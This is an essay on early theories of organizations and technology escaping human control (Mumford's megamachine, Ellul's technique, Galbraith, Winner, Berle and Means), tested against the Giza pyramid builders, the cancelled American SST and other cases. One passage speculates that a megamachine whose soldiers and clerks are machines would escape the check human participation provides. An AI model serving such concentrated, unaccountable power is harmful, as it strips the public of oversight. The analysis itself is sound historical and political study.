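# Megamachine, technique, technostructure and autonomous technology: early theories of organizations beyond human control, and AI-run organizations

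## What it means for an organization or a technology to escape human direction

Modern social thinkers have repeatedly argued that organizations and technical systems can escape the control of the people who built them. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross gave a recent version of this argument in his December 2017 lecture *Dude, you broke the Future!*, which describes a company as an old and very slow artificial intelligence (AI). Its goal is to bring in money, and it uses human beings as replaceable parts. On this view, people can learn how a powerful machine with a fixed goal would behave by looking at what companies have already done.

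Four writers made a related claim decades earlier. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, wrote about "technique", his name for all methods, in every field of activity, that people arrive at rationally and choose for efficiency. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines, used "megamachine" for a mass of people under central command who work like the parts of one machine. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used "technostructure" for the managers, engineers and specialists whose group decisions run a large corporation. The political scientist Langdon Winner (1977) collected these and many similar complaints in *Autonomous Technology*, and used its title as a label for every view that technology is somehow out of human control.

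In these books, technology means much more than machines. Winner distinguishes apparatus (physical devices), technique (skills, methods and routines) and organization, which covers factories, bureaucracies, armies, research teams and other arrangements of people for getting something done. In this broad sense, a tax office is a technology even if it has no computers. Winner uses the term networks for large systems that join people and devices across great distances.

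The claim that a technology has escaped human direction does not require the technology to have a will. The writers Winner discusses had come to doubt whether three common-sense beliefs hold in practice: that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that it is a neutral tool they can put to good or bad use. The biologist René Dubos, whom Winner quotes, observed that technology cannot in theory escape human control, yet in practice follows a largely independent course.

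Winner reports an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy, who thought that talk of runaway weapons hid the people who decide on them. Men may be captives, Melman wrote, "but only of other men". The memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, lend the objection some force, since Speer partly excused the crimes of the Nazi regime by blaming unleashed technology. Winner rejects that excuse and admits that his own approach is one-sided, but he keeps the approach because he thinks the usual ways of talking about politics miss something. Melman's objection still stands as a warning that calling something "out of control" is incomplete unless one also says whose control it has escaped and whether somebody else now controls it.

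### Three meanings of "out of control"

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an organization or agent should act, such as the owners of a company, the voters of a country, or the users of a service. The term makes it possible to separate three complaints that the literature often conflates.

Sometimes technologies produce a result that nobody intended. A city, for example, may grow louder every year although no driver, builder or airline set out to make it louder. Winner calls the general pattern technological drift. People develop many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and these interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. The people harmed often find out too late to organize against the result, and can then only ask for compensation.

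Unintended results are weak evidence of escape, however, because all human action has them. Solon of Athens warned in verse that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Winner also points out that many of technology's unintended effects were foreseeable. Anyone could have predicted the noise of cities, for example, and limited it before it endangered health. He argues that people who introduce a new technology count on getting more out of it than they planned, so they seldom try to prevent the effects they did not plan. If he is right, much of what is called loss of control happens because people choose not to look for these effects.

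In other cases the principals know what they want but cannot change course. Suppose that the residents of a city dislike the way their utility makes electricity. They no longer have an easy way to act on that objection, because they still need light, lifts and refrigerators tonight, and the utility needs its power stations, fuel and cables to supply them. Winner remarked that he voted "for" the whole network of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, each time he switched on his electric typewriter.

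It is hard to tell whether people cannot change an organization or technology or are unwilling to accept what they would lose by changing it. Residents who could shut a power station but keep it because they prefer to have electric light have made a choice, even if they complain about it. There is stronger evidence that an organization or technology has escaped human direction when people with the formal authority to change it have tried and failed.

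The remaining possibility is that the goals have changed to suit the system. Winner calls this reverse adaptation, and his example is the school test. Schools adopt a standardized test to find out what pupils have learned. Because a computer scores it, it can measure only what pupils can show by marking squares in pencil during a four-hour exam. Pupils and teachers soon learn what earns marks, and many American pupils in their last year of high school spend most of their time practising it. An official of the testing organization said teachers feared that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it. By then, good scores have become the school's goal, when they had originally been a sign of education.

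The example illustrates how the process works but is weaker evidence of how common it is, because it rests on the worries of teachers and an official, not on any measurement of how well pupils wrote. It is also hard to interpret, because people often revise their goals for good reasons. A school that drops a subject because parents no longer want it has not escaped anyone's control. A change is suspicious when the new goal happens to be the one that the existing machinery can most easily meet, and nobody ever decided, on the pupils' behalf, that it was the better goal.

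A goal that has changed is also harder to notice than one that has been blocked. The residents in the electricity example can still say what they wanted and complain that they did not get it, but a school that has come to equate education with test scores will count rising scores as success.

### Owners who do not control

The best-documented early case of principals losing control involves the shareholders of large American companies. Adam Smith had seen the danger in the eighteenth century. According to a summary of his argument by the reference publisher EBSCO, managers of other people's money will not watch over it with full care, because they neither gain from doing so nor bear the losses if they don't.

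In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control, in which many small shareholders own a company while salaried managers run it. In the nineteenth century, they observed, individuals or small groups typically owned a business and either ran it or appointed the people who did. The large corporation combined the property of tens or even hundreds of thousands of owners under one management. Berle and Means compared the investor, who gave up the direction of his wealth, with the independent craftsman who had given up the direction of his own labour by entering a factory. The investor might become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

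Means (1931) had set out the evidence a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, where he argued that economists needed three concepts instead of the two they had used. Ownership means having interests in an enterprise, control means having powers over it, and management means acting for it. A child who inherits a business has the interests, while the guardian has the powers. Means proposed that, for practical purposes, a corporation is controlled by whoever can actually choose its board of directors.

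In a company with widely scattered shares, the existing management usually chooses the directors. A small shareholder can ignore the annual election, attend and cast a few votes, or sign a proxy, a form that hands the vote to a committee appointed by the management. That committee elects the directors, so the managers can keep choosing their own successors while owning almost none of the stock. At the end of 1929 the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, a savings and loan association of the railroad's own employees, held 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7 per cent, and no director had as much as 0.1 per cent.

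Means then classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance, which held nearly half of all such corporate wealth. Management had ultimate control of 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies, with 6 per cent of the wealth. These figures are partly estimates, since Means lacked reasonably reliable information for more than a third of the companies and admitted that many of his entries were "careful guesses". They also depend on where he drew the line between control by a large minority shareholder and control by management, which was at roughly 20 per cent of the stock, with some exceptions.

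Means also recorded shareholder revolts. Shareholders threw out the management of the Childs restaurant chain, which was accused of trying to turn its customers into vegetarians. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 per cent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, tried to remove the company's chairman, who had refused to resign and had the support of the whole board. Rockefeller paid for a campaign among the other shareholders and won with 59 per cent of all outstanding votes. Owners still had power, but it had become very expensive to use, and Means doubted whether someone with less money and prestige could have done the same.

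The shareholders had lost control to managers, who were identifiable people, and Melman would have found nothing mysterious in that. A company can escape its owners' control and still be under human direction. To show that it has escaped human direction, one must also show that the managers are following requirements they did not set.

Others had approached that step in different ways. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (published in 1922, after his death), argued that a fully developed bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy, and that its political master is an amateur compared with its trained officials. James Burnham, an American political theorist, extended the argument about companies to whole societies in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), which predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class.

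### The main books, and how to test them

| Date | Book | What has escaped | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (English translation 1964) | Ellul, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (*The Technological Society*) | Technique, the whole body of efficient methods | Everyone, including the technicians |
| 1967 and 1970 | Mumford, *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes) | The megamachine | The people who serve as its parts, more than the rulers who command it |
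| 1967 | Galbraith, *The New Industrial State* | The large corporation under its technostructure | Shareholders, and to a large extent customers and the state |
| 1977 | Winner, *Autonomous Technology* | Large technical systems with requirements of their own | The citizens and officials nominally in charge |

The last column matters most because the four writers disagree about who remains in control. Mumford and Galbraith both identify people with power, even if they are not the people whom textbooks describe as being in charge. Ellul, in a passage that Winner quotes, denies that the human being is "in any sense the agent of choice". In his view, people merely record which method gives the best results, and a machine could do the same. Winner takes a milder position. He thinks human beings keep a nominal place in large systems but tend to obey the requirements of the systems they supposedly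 govern.

Theories this broad can be made to fit almost any outcome. If a government builds an enormous project, a follower of Ellul can say that efficiency required it, and can say the same if the government cancels the project. One can guard against this by asking in every case what the theory predicted, what would have counted against it, and what happened.

The evidence that counts against a theory depends on the kind of escape it alleges. If a plan shows that someone wanted the outcome, the claim that nobody intended it is false. If the principals reversed course without intolerable losses, they were not helpless. If an organization gave up growth or income because its original purpose required it, that purpose still guided its decisions.

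Ellul's claim is also easier to challenge than Winner's because it is more sweeping. Ellul denies that people have a choice, so one clear case of people refusing the most efficient method, for reasons unrelated to efficiency, would damage his argument. Winner allowed that people do choose and direct many technical changes, and offered to agree with any reader who sent him a list of them. A single case of successful human control therefore does not refute his argument. It would seriously weaken his argument if large systems regularly shrank or closed once they had done what people built them to do.

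Establishing what happened can also be hard. It requires records of who wanted what and when, such as minutes, budgets, votes and testimony. Without a statement of purpose from before the system was running, nobody can tell whether a goal changed or was never sincere.

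## Pyramid building in Egypt and Mumford's megamachine

More than 4,500 years ago, Egyptian workers built the Great Pyramid at Giza as a tomb for the pharaoh Khufu. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Built the Pyramids?* (2003), they moved six and a half million tons of stone into position with only wood and rope. Lewis Mumford believed they could do this because Egypt's kings had invented the megamachine, a machine whose parts were all human beings. In *The First Megamachine* (1966), he treated the pyramids as its first and clearest example.

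Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. He took his definition from the nineteenth-century German engineer Franz Reuleaux, who described a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and do work. He argued that a gang of men dragging a sledge fits this definition if discipline has reduced them to the mechanical task alone.

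### The parts of the machine

Orders began with the king. Egyptians regarded him as divine, and Mumford thought this belief made the king's commands effective far beyond the reach of his voice. The king also punished disobedience with torture, mutilation or death. Mumford (1967) linked divine kingship with large public works in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, citing the Third Dynasty of Ur in Mesopotamia, a period of extensive building in which every king except the founder claimed to be a god. He called this evidence decisive, although it comes from only one dynasty.

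The priests supplied knowledge and religious sanction. They kept the calendar, watched the stars, and interpreted eclipses and animal entrails. No king could safely act without their support. In Mumford's account, they had to keep this knowledge secret because outsiders would otherwise have noticed its errors.

A bureaucracy of scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses carried the orders. Mumford compared it to the transmission gear of an engine. He thought that it originated nothing and that a good official passed on each command exactly as he received it. The same officials collected the taxes that paid for the work and rounded up the workers by force. Mumford described the army as another human machine, probably older than the labour force. Physical coercion was used throughout the system.

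The workers included skilled craftsmen and a much larger number of farmers, whom the state drafted every three months. Mumford wrote that they gave up all initiative while they served, and that they would have felt at home on a modern assembly line.

Mumford put the size of this machine at 100,000 men, with a total power of roughly 10,000 horsepower. That is about 75 watts per man, which is reasonable for steady physical work, so the power estimate depends almost entirely on the number of men. He thought that Egypt had at most four or five million people, so building the pyramid would have occupied at least one in fifty of them.

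Mumford's main evidence for the machine was the precision of the Great Pyramid, whose sides are about 755 feet long and differ in length by less than eight inches. He reasoned that only a machine could have worked so exactly. This inference is weak, because skilled masons with good surveying methods can also work exactly, and we cannot tell from a finished wall how much initiative they had.

Mumford called the machine invisible because it consisted only of people and held together only while they accepted the king's command as beyond challenge. Once they stopped, it broke up and left no apparatus for archaeologists to find. Its dependence on obedience also made it fragile. Mumford believed that it "went dead" when royal power failed, and that a great revolt broke Egypt apart soon after the largest pyramids were built.

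### The workers' town at Giza

The people who built the pyramids left more traces than Mumford supposed. The American archaeologist Mark Lehner searched for their settlement south of the Sphinx, expecting a city of about 20,000 people. Harvard Magazine reported that his team found two towns side by side. One had grown irregularly, and Lehner thinks permanent workers lived there. The other had a formal grid of streets and 40 long galleries in four blocks.

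Lehner believes the galleries were barracks. In PBS's *Excavating the Lost City* he estimated that they could sleep 1,600 to 2,000 people, or 4,000 if they had an upper floor. He compared the work to military service, with people serving for weeks or months of the year and then going home. The barracks idea is still a hypothesis. *Giza Botanical Area Descriptions*, an account of the excavated areas, treats the crews' identity as unknown, although it mentions a raised platform near the door of two galleries where an overseer or guard may have slept.

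The town is also slightly too late to be direct evidence about the Great Pyramid. Seals found there date from the reigns of Khafre and Menkaure, Khufu's son and grandson, who built the other two large pyramids at Giza.

Mumford's figure of 100,000 men matches the one the Greek historian Herodotus gave about two thousand years after the event. Some recent estimates are as low as a few thousand because they allow for decades of construction. Live Science's *Giza Secret Revealed* puts the workforce for Menkaure's pyramid at about 10,000 and reports an estimate that the town slaughtered more than 4,000 pounds of meat a day. Rawi's *Feeding the Forces* also gives 10,000 workers and lists their supplies for a ten-day week: 7,760 kilograms of grain, 1,680 kilograms of fish, ten cattle and 36 sheep or goats. Over ten days, that much grain would give each person less than 80 grams a day, so the list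 probably describes one day's supplies.

With 10,000 men, Mumford's machine would have had about 1,000 horsepower, a tenth of what he claimed. His figure of 100,000 men could still be about right as the number who served over a year. Rawi describes the galleries as housing for people who served for one month. If 10,000 people were at work at any time and all of them were replaced every month, 120,000 would have served in a year. The real number would be lower, since some workers were permanent. Even so, the project could have drawn workers from a very large number of households without ever having 100,000 men on the site at once.

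The town weakens Mumford's comparison with an assembly line. Its bakeries mostly made bread as an ordinary Egyptian household did, repeating the process many times. The galleries had the elements of an ordinary house, stretched to a massive scale. Lehner argues that state projects with real economies of scale came about 1,500 years later, although the unusually large bread pots suggest that the bakers were beginning to look for such economies. On this evidence, the state got its results by repeating household methods on a large scale and had not yet broken work down into standard motions.

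The workers also ate well. Many of the animal bones come from male cattle under two years old, a source of prime beef, and there was enough meat to feed several thousand people every day. A cemetery of pyramid builders lies nearby, where a head carpenter had his own tomb. Many Egyptologists conclude that the builders were not slaves, and some think they worked out of religious conviction. The food and burials show that the state valued these people, but states have often fed conscripts well and buried them with honour, so villagers may not have been free to refuse the summons. The best meat may also have gone mainly to skilled workers.

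### The logbooks of Merer

Better evidence about the Great Pyramid itself comes from papyri that a French and Egyptian team led by Pierre Tallet found in 2013 at Wadi el-Jarf, an abandoned harbour on the Red Sea. The papyri include logbooks from the last years of Khufu's reign, some of them kept by an inspector named Merer. *The Red Sea Scrolls*, a London Review of Books review of a book by Tallet and Lehner, describes how Merer's men loaded limestone at the Tura quarries, shipped it to Giza and went back for more.

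*An Overview*, the English summary in the scholarly edition of the papyri, reconstructs how the workers were organized. Merer's section had about 40 men, an estimate based mainly on their rations, and was one of four sections in a team of about 160. (An earlier report, Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's Oldest Papyrus and What It Can Tell Us*, put Merer's crew at about 200.) An inspector probably led each section, and a scribe named Dedi kept records for the whole team. Ankhhaf, Khufu's half-brother and vizier (chief minister), was most probably in overall charge. Merer's men made about three round trips every ten days. The Past's *The Red Sea Scrolls* estimates that their ship could carry about 30 blocks of about 2.5 tonnes each, or 75 tonnes a trip.

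Much of this supports Mumford. A chain of command ran from the king's family down to a crew of 40, and officials used written records to coordinate it. Sections could relieve one another, as when two took over Merer's duties at a royal institution. The project also drew in agricultural surplus from across the country. According to papyri from a later period, the labour gangs had the same kind of divisions as the staff who served in the pyramid temples, which suggests a link between work and religious service.

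But Merer's men do not fit Mumford's description of the workers. Within about a year they carried stone, maintained canals, opened a dyke to flood a basin, probably built a jetty in the Nile Delta, and sailed on the Red Sea. They received bread, beer and, as rewards, lengths of cloth. Their records call them by a term that Egyptians also used for the royal court. Other gangs had names such as "Friends of Khufu" and "Drunkards of Menkaure", which are hard to reconcile with the idea that the workers had lost all trace of personality. Mumford knew of similar graffiti but still saw the men as obedient hands.

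The scribes passed orders down, but they also wrote the logs to report finished work to people higher up, and Dedi chose what to include in his. He mostly recorded the sections working near him, but he noted Merer's crew on the day they opened the dyke. An official who decides what his superiors learn has some power over them, and Mumford left this out of his account of the Egyptian bureaucracy.

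However, Merer's team was an elite and only a small part of the workforce, so it is a poor guide to how everyone lived. The London Review of Books contrasts these 160 well-paid workers with the miserable masses in Herodotus, but much less is known about the men who cut and dragged stone at the quarries beside the pyramids. There was certainly coercion elsewhere in the system. Khufu's father, Sneferu, set up new farming estates along the Nile, and his state moved many people to them, often by force.

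The evidence is against Mumford's claim that the megamachine was fragile. The pharaoh Unas, who died about two hundred years after Khufu, still had a pyramid and the officials to build it, so the organization had survived the deaths of many kings. The main challenge to royal control came from inside the organization, because the new estates made regional administrators richer and more powerful. This resembles American shareholders' loss of control to their managers more than a machine that nobody directs.

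### The machine rebuilt

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, published two years before his essay on the pyramids, Mumford (1964) divided technology into two kinds. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy, and the craftsman or farmer actively directs it even when using machines. Authoritarian technics is centralized, uses people as standard, replaceable parts, and can take on projects too large for any village. He thought the two had existed side by side since the late Neolithic period, with democratic technics weak but durable and authoritarian technics powerful but unstable.

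Mumford argued that Western countries restored absolute command in their factories and armies while removing their absolute kings. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the modern age. Ellul denied that technique could be made democratic, but Mumford thought people could cut back large systems enough to leave room for human choice. He suggested, for example, redesigning cities for pedestrians.

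The distinction is easier to apply to a way of organizing work than to a device. Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, uses Mumford's ideas to criticize AI scribes, programs that record and summarize conversations between doctors and patients. He fears that they will turn doctors into operators of a mechanical system, but he also says the outcome depends on whether doctors spend the time they save on patients or the institution fills it with more work. His argument is conceptual and includes no data on what clinics do. If the outcome does depend on how that time is used, the same program could belong to either kind of technics, depending on who controls the schedule.

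By 1970 Mumford had a fuller history of how the megamachine returned, which Zachary Loeb summarizes in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*. In this account, the French Revolution replaced the power of the king with that of the nation state, the First World War brought scientists into government service, and the atom bomb gave the state destructive power on a new scale. Scientists became the new priesthood. Mumford called the whole complex the "pentagon of power", after the headquarters of the American military.

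The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atom bomb, fits Mumford's list of the megamachine's parts well. It had government authority, scientists with secret knowledge, military direction and a large workforce, most of whom did not know what they were making. The project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and the fact that it continued after Germany surrendered is some evidence of momentum. But two successive presidents could have stopped it and chose not to, so it is a better example of concentrated power than of lost control.

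In Mumford's account, the computer completed the new machine. *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* (Mumford, 1970) described the Sun God, the Egyptian symbol of central power, as the model of perfection for all human institutions. As Loeb recounts, Mumford then called the computer the eye of this god and predicted that no action or conversation, and possibly in time no dream or thought, would escape it. Loeb sees this as a good description of Google, Facebook and surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Mumford foresaw how much of ordinary life computers would record, but he was less accurate in putting a single central computer in command, since Loeb's own examples are several organizations, some of which compete for data.

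### From bribe to blackmail

Mumford thought that a modern megamachine wins people's consent with what he called a "magnificent bribe", because it cannot rely on them believing that their ruler is a god. Everyone could have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that few people had ever enjoyed. In return, they had to ask only for what the system provided, and accept everything it offered in the amounts it required. Mumford admitted that the goods were real, but he objected that anyone who accepted the bargain would have no further choices.

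The idea explains why people might tolerate a system they dislike, but they may have chosen the goods it provides, like the residents who keep a power station for its light. Mumford's essay gives no case in which people tried to withdraw and could not.

Loeb tries to close this gap by arguing that the bribe works while a technology is new, and that "megatechnic blackmail" replaces it once people depend on the technology. A person may join a social network because it is enjoyable, and later stay to avoid missing the friends, news and invitations that have moved there. Loeb cites the media scholar José van Dijck, who wrote that opting out of such services was hardly possible, and interviews in which young people told the psychologist Sherry Turkle about their fear of missing out. He also cites Laura Portwood-Stacer's finding that giving up Facebook is a privilege that not everyone has.

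This improves on the idea of the bribe, because people can now see the harm and still have a lot to lose by leaving. How much they lose also depends on what everybody else does, so one person's decision to stay is weak evidence that the group is content. But being afraid of missing out is not the same as trying to leave and failing. It is also hard to imagine a use of technology that would count against Loeb's theory. He counts a choice between competing services as a choice within the megamachine, and thinks that an activist and a president both strengthen it when they use the same app.

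### A machine with a master

A more basic objection to using the megamachine as an example of technology out of control is that kings ordered the pyramids as tombs for kings. Even the definition of a machine that Mumford borrowed includes the words "under human control". The workers had lost control of their labour, but Khufu got what he wanted, which fits Seymour Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men.

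Mumford had an answer only for the modern machine. He claimed that authority now lay in the system itself rather than with a visible ruler, even in dictatorships, and that the system had trapped its own managers and scientists. If so, there would be no king to confront and nobody could change course. But he offered little evidence that the managers and scientists had tried to change course and failed. He also said that they identified the system's goods with their own well-being and felt compelled to extend their power, which would explain equally well why they never tried.

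Mumford did not always give this answer. In the passages from 1970 that Loeb quotes, he sometimes describes the computer as the king who makes the decisions and sometimes only as the eye through which a king watches his subjects. In a letter to a friend, he warned that people's lives would be in the hands of "those who control the system". Loeb takes him to have predicted that computers would strengthen those who already held power. A computer that decides for everyone would be beyond human direction, while one that a ruler uses to watch his subjects gives him more control than Khufu had.

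Given this objection, what the megamachine shows depends on who the principal is. The Egyptian state served the king fairly well, at least until its regional officials grew strong. But if the principal is the public, a machine that obeys its operator perfectly can still be out of the principal's control. This old political problem gets worse as the machine becomes more obedient.

Replacing the megamachine's human parts with machines would make it worse still. Mumford thought the ancient megamachine's most serious weakness was that it depended on people, who could resist and had purposes of their own, and that automation had finally overcome this weakness. Khufu's officials had to feed Merer's crew, reward them with cloth, and keep the workers believing in the king. A government whose soldiers and clerks were machines would depend much less on people's belief and could pay much smaller bribes,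 and its subjects would lose the check on it that their participation had given them.

An automated megamachine would still need some people. Mumford observed that automated factories only hide the people they depend on. Somebody has to build the machines, repair them and supply them with power, and those people could refuse. But they would be far fewer than an army of conscripts, so a ruler could more easily reward them generously or watch them closely. The ruler would also have to be sure that the machines obeyed, and Egypt offers no evidence on this because its megamachine was made entirely of people.

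## The cancelled American supersonic airliner and Ellul's technique

Mumford's megamachine had a king at its head. Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, argued that nobody holds that position in modern society. Rulers, managers and engineers all follow the search for efficient methods, and in his view none of them directs it. The American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, is a good test of this theory because Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

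In the simplest sense, a technique is any regular method of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Ellul calls all such methods modern technique once people choose them for efficiency. Modern technique includes filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines.

Older societies had techniques too, but Ellul thought they treated efficiency as only one reason among several for choosing a method. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers, for example, came in at least nine forms, because smiths and owners cared about its looks as well as its use. Ellul believed that since the nineteenth century efficiency had become the only reason that counted.

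### The six characteristics of modern technique

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, sets out six characteristics that Ellul gave to modern technique. (Ellul also named rationality and artificiality, but thought them too familiar to need discussion.)

Automatism means that once people have measured the results of several methods, they don't really choose between them, just as they don't choose whether four is greater than three. Early sewing machines had cast-iron flowers on them and the first tractors had engraved bulls' heads, but manufacturers soon dropped these ornaments because they were wasteful and could throw a wheel out of balance. Ellul thought that talk of liberty and justice had become the same kind of ornament on modern government. He admitted that a company may delay a change by keeping an old machine until it has paid for it, or by using a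 patent to hold back a better one (Elwell, 2026, *The Sociology of Technique*).

Self-augmentation means that technical growth causes more technical growth. Cars brought congestion, accidents and sprawling suburbs, and governments responded with more roads, which often brought more congestion. Ellul's two laws of self-augmentation are that technical progress is irreversible within a given society, and that it grows geometrically because people can combine each new method with all the existing ones. Thousands of technicians make the small improvements, so it hardly matters who any one of them is.

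Ellul used the word "monism" to mean that all techniques share one nature and form a single whole, so that people cannot keep the good uses and reject the bad. His example was atomic energy, where he thought researchers had to develop the bomb before they could develop the power station. The history does not support this. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942, before anyone had a bomb, although they built it as a step towards one. Canada, Germany and Japan have since built nuclear power stations without building a bomb.

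Techniques are linked because one creates a practical need for another. Machines that made more goods required better ways of selling them. Factories needed workers to live nearby, and the crowded cities that resulted needed town planning and mass entertainment to make life tolerable.

Universalism is both geographical and cultural. Ports, ships and railways all over the world work to much the same standards. Technique has also spread into almost every part of life, including art, because painters and writers depend on methods of finance and communication to reach the public.

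Autonomy results from the other five characteristics. Ellul claimed that technical progress causes economic and political change rather than depending on it, and that technique is not subject to moral judgement from outside. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, picks out automation as perhaps Ellul's clearest example. Ellul thought that industry and the armed forces adopted automatic machinery because it had become possible, and that the economic, political and moral reasons came afterwards. He offered little separate proof of autonomy because he thought he had already shown it in describing the other characteristics. The claim therefore depends heavily on automatism, the part of the theory in which people lose the choice.

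### What automatism rules out

The argument for automatism has four steps:

1. People stop discussing ends. Speed, growth or victory seems so obviously good that only the means are left to discuss.
2. Experts compare the available means by measuring their efficiency.
3. One method comes out ahead of the rest.
4. Anyone who uses a different method does worse, by losing the war or selling fewer goods, so no real choice remains.

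If this is right, a society may be slow to adopt a better method because of ignorance, debt or patents, but it cannot knowingly reject a working method more powerful than its current one for the sake of some other value.

The argument's weak point is how to measure efficiency. An aircraft can be the fastest way to cross an ocean and also the most expensive, so nobody can say which aircraft is most efficient without first deciding what counts as a benefit or a drawback. That is a decision about ends, and the argument works only where everyone already agrees on it or nobody notices that someone has made it.

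### The aeroplane that Congress refused

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. In June 1963, within days of Pan American taking options on it, President Kennedy announced an American programme, for which the government would pay three quarters of the development cost. Boeing won the competition to build the aircraft. Its design would carry about 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, whereas Concorde carried about 100 at twice the speed of sound. Airlines reserved delivery positions for 122 of the Boeing aircraft.

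In its first years the programme looked much as Ellul would have expected. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, a foreign rival was ahead, and officials mostly argued about how to build the American aircraft. But an aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave across the ground, which people below hear as a loud double bang. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to up to eight of these sonic booms a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

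William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined the campaign. They objected to the booms, to noise around airports and to possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Other critics said that the aircraft would lose money and that ordinary taxpayers would be paying for a few rich people to fly. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the programme for the Nixon White House, testified against it. Supporters argued that the SST would create jobs and export earnings, and that without it the United States would lose its lead in aviation to Europe and the Soviet Union.

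On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate did the same six days later by 51 to 46. The House reversed its vote in May, but by then Boeing's chairman had said that restarting the work would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused again. The government had spent close to a billion dollars, including the cost of closing down the programme, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

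Someone who accepts Ellul's theory can reply that the SST was simply inefficient and that Congress calculated correctly. Concorde's record supports this. Most airlines gave up their options, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. Fourteen aircraft flew in regular service between 1976 and 2003, and they burned far more fuel per passenger than a Boeing 747. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde, but only because the British and French governments had written off its development costs. The debate in Congress was also partly about money, so nobody can be sure that concerns about noise or the atmosphere decided such a close vote.

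But this defence cannot explain both why American legislators turned down supersonic airliners and why Britain and France went on building one in the same years. On any single measure of efficiency, at least one side went against it. Britain also had a reason other than efficiency to stay in the project. The Labour government that took office in 1964 wanted to cancel Concorde, but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause. Britain's leaders knew what they wanted and could not easily get it, which is one way an organization can escape its principals. In this case, though, the obstacle was a commitment that earlier ministers had signed.

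The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over American land is a clearer test of Ellul's theory than the vote. Concorde had been flying for four years by then, and it could have saved passengers hours between New York and Los Angeles. The FAA banned these flights because of the noise for people on the ground. A defender of Ellul could call the ban efficient by counting noise as a form of inefficiency, but if efficiency includes whatever people care about, the theory no longer rules anything out. The ban is also evidence against monism, because it prohibited supersonic flight over land but still allowed it over the ocean, where it did little harm.

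Supersonic flight is coming back. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban on supersonic flights over land with a noise standard, complaining that the ban had weakened American competitiveness. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft that Lockheed Martin built to reduce the sonic boom to a soft thump, first flew that October.

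Even if Congress only delayed the inevitable, as Ellul's followers could argue, it did so for fifty years, and the ban changed what engineers tried to build. Boom plans to fly over land at speeds and heights at which the shock wave bends away before it reaches the ground, and the whole purpose of the X-59 is to be quiet. These designers spent years working to satisfy a limitation from outside, although Ellul wrote that technique accepts none.

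### Other technologies that people held back

The SST might be a rare exception. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three of these cases, which the researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied in detail.

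One is geoengineering by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Another is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which drug companies could have done in the covid pandemic to get results faster. The first such trial took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. Earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards have little reason to allow these trials, since people will blame them if a volunteer dies but will not thank them for the lives a faster vaccine saves.

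Nuclear power is the strongest evidence against Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible. Italy banned it, and Germany decided in 2011 to shut down working reactors and closed the last of them in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply. Self-augmentation can therefore stall when people use a technique less.

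Some refusals to pursue a technology depend on very few people. Climate scientists treated research on geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had declined to pursue, so its collection cannot show how common such refusals are. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other plausible cases, including the genetic engineering of humans and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the group has not investigated them. The group also questions how strong the incentives were. For example, an earlier covid vaccine might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but a drug company would have received only a small part of that. Still, a few good counterexamples are enough to refute a claim as sweeping as Ellul's.

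### Who does the choosing?

Leo Marx (1997), a historian of American culture, objected in *Technology* to sentences such as "Technology is changing the way we live", in which an abstract noun seems to be doing something. He pointed out that the locomotive is only a small part of a railway, which also includes tracks, companies, investors, trained crews, and laws that fix the width of the track and the time of day. "Technology" came into general use as a name for such mixtures, and he thought it was far too vague to be the cause of anything.

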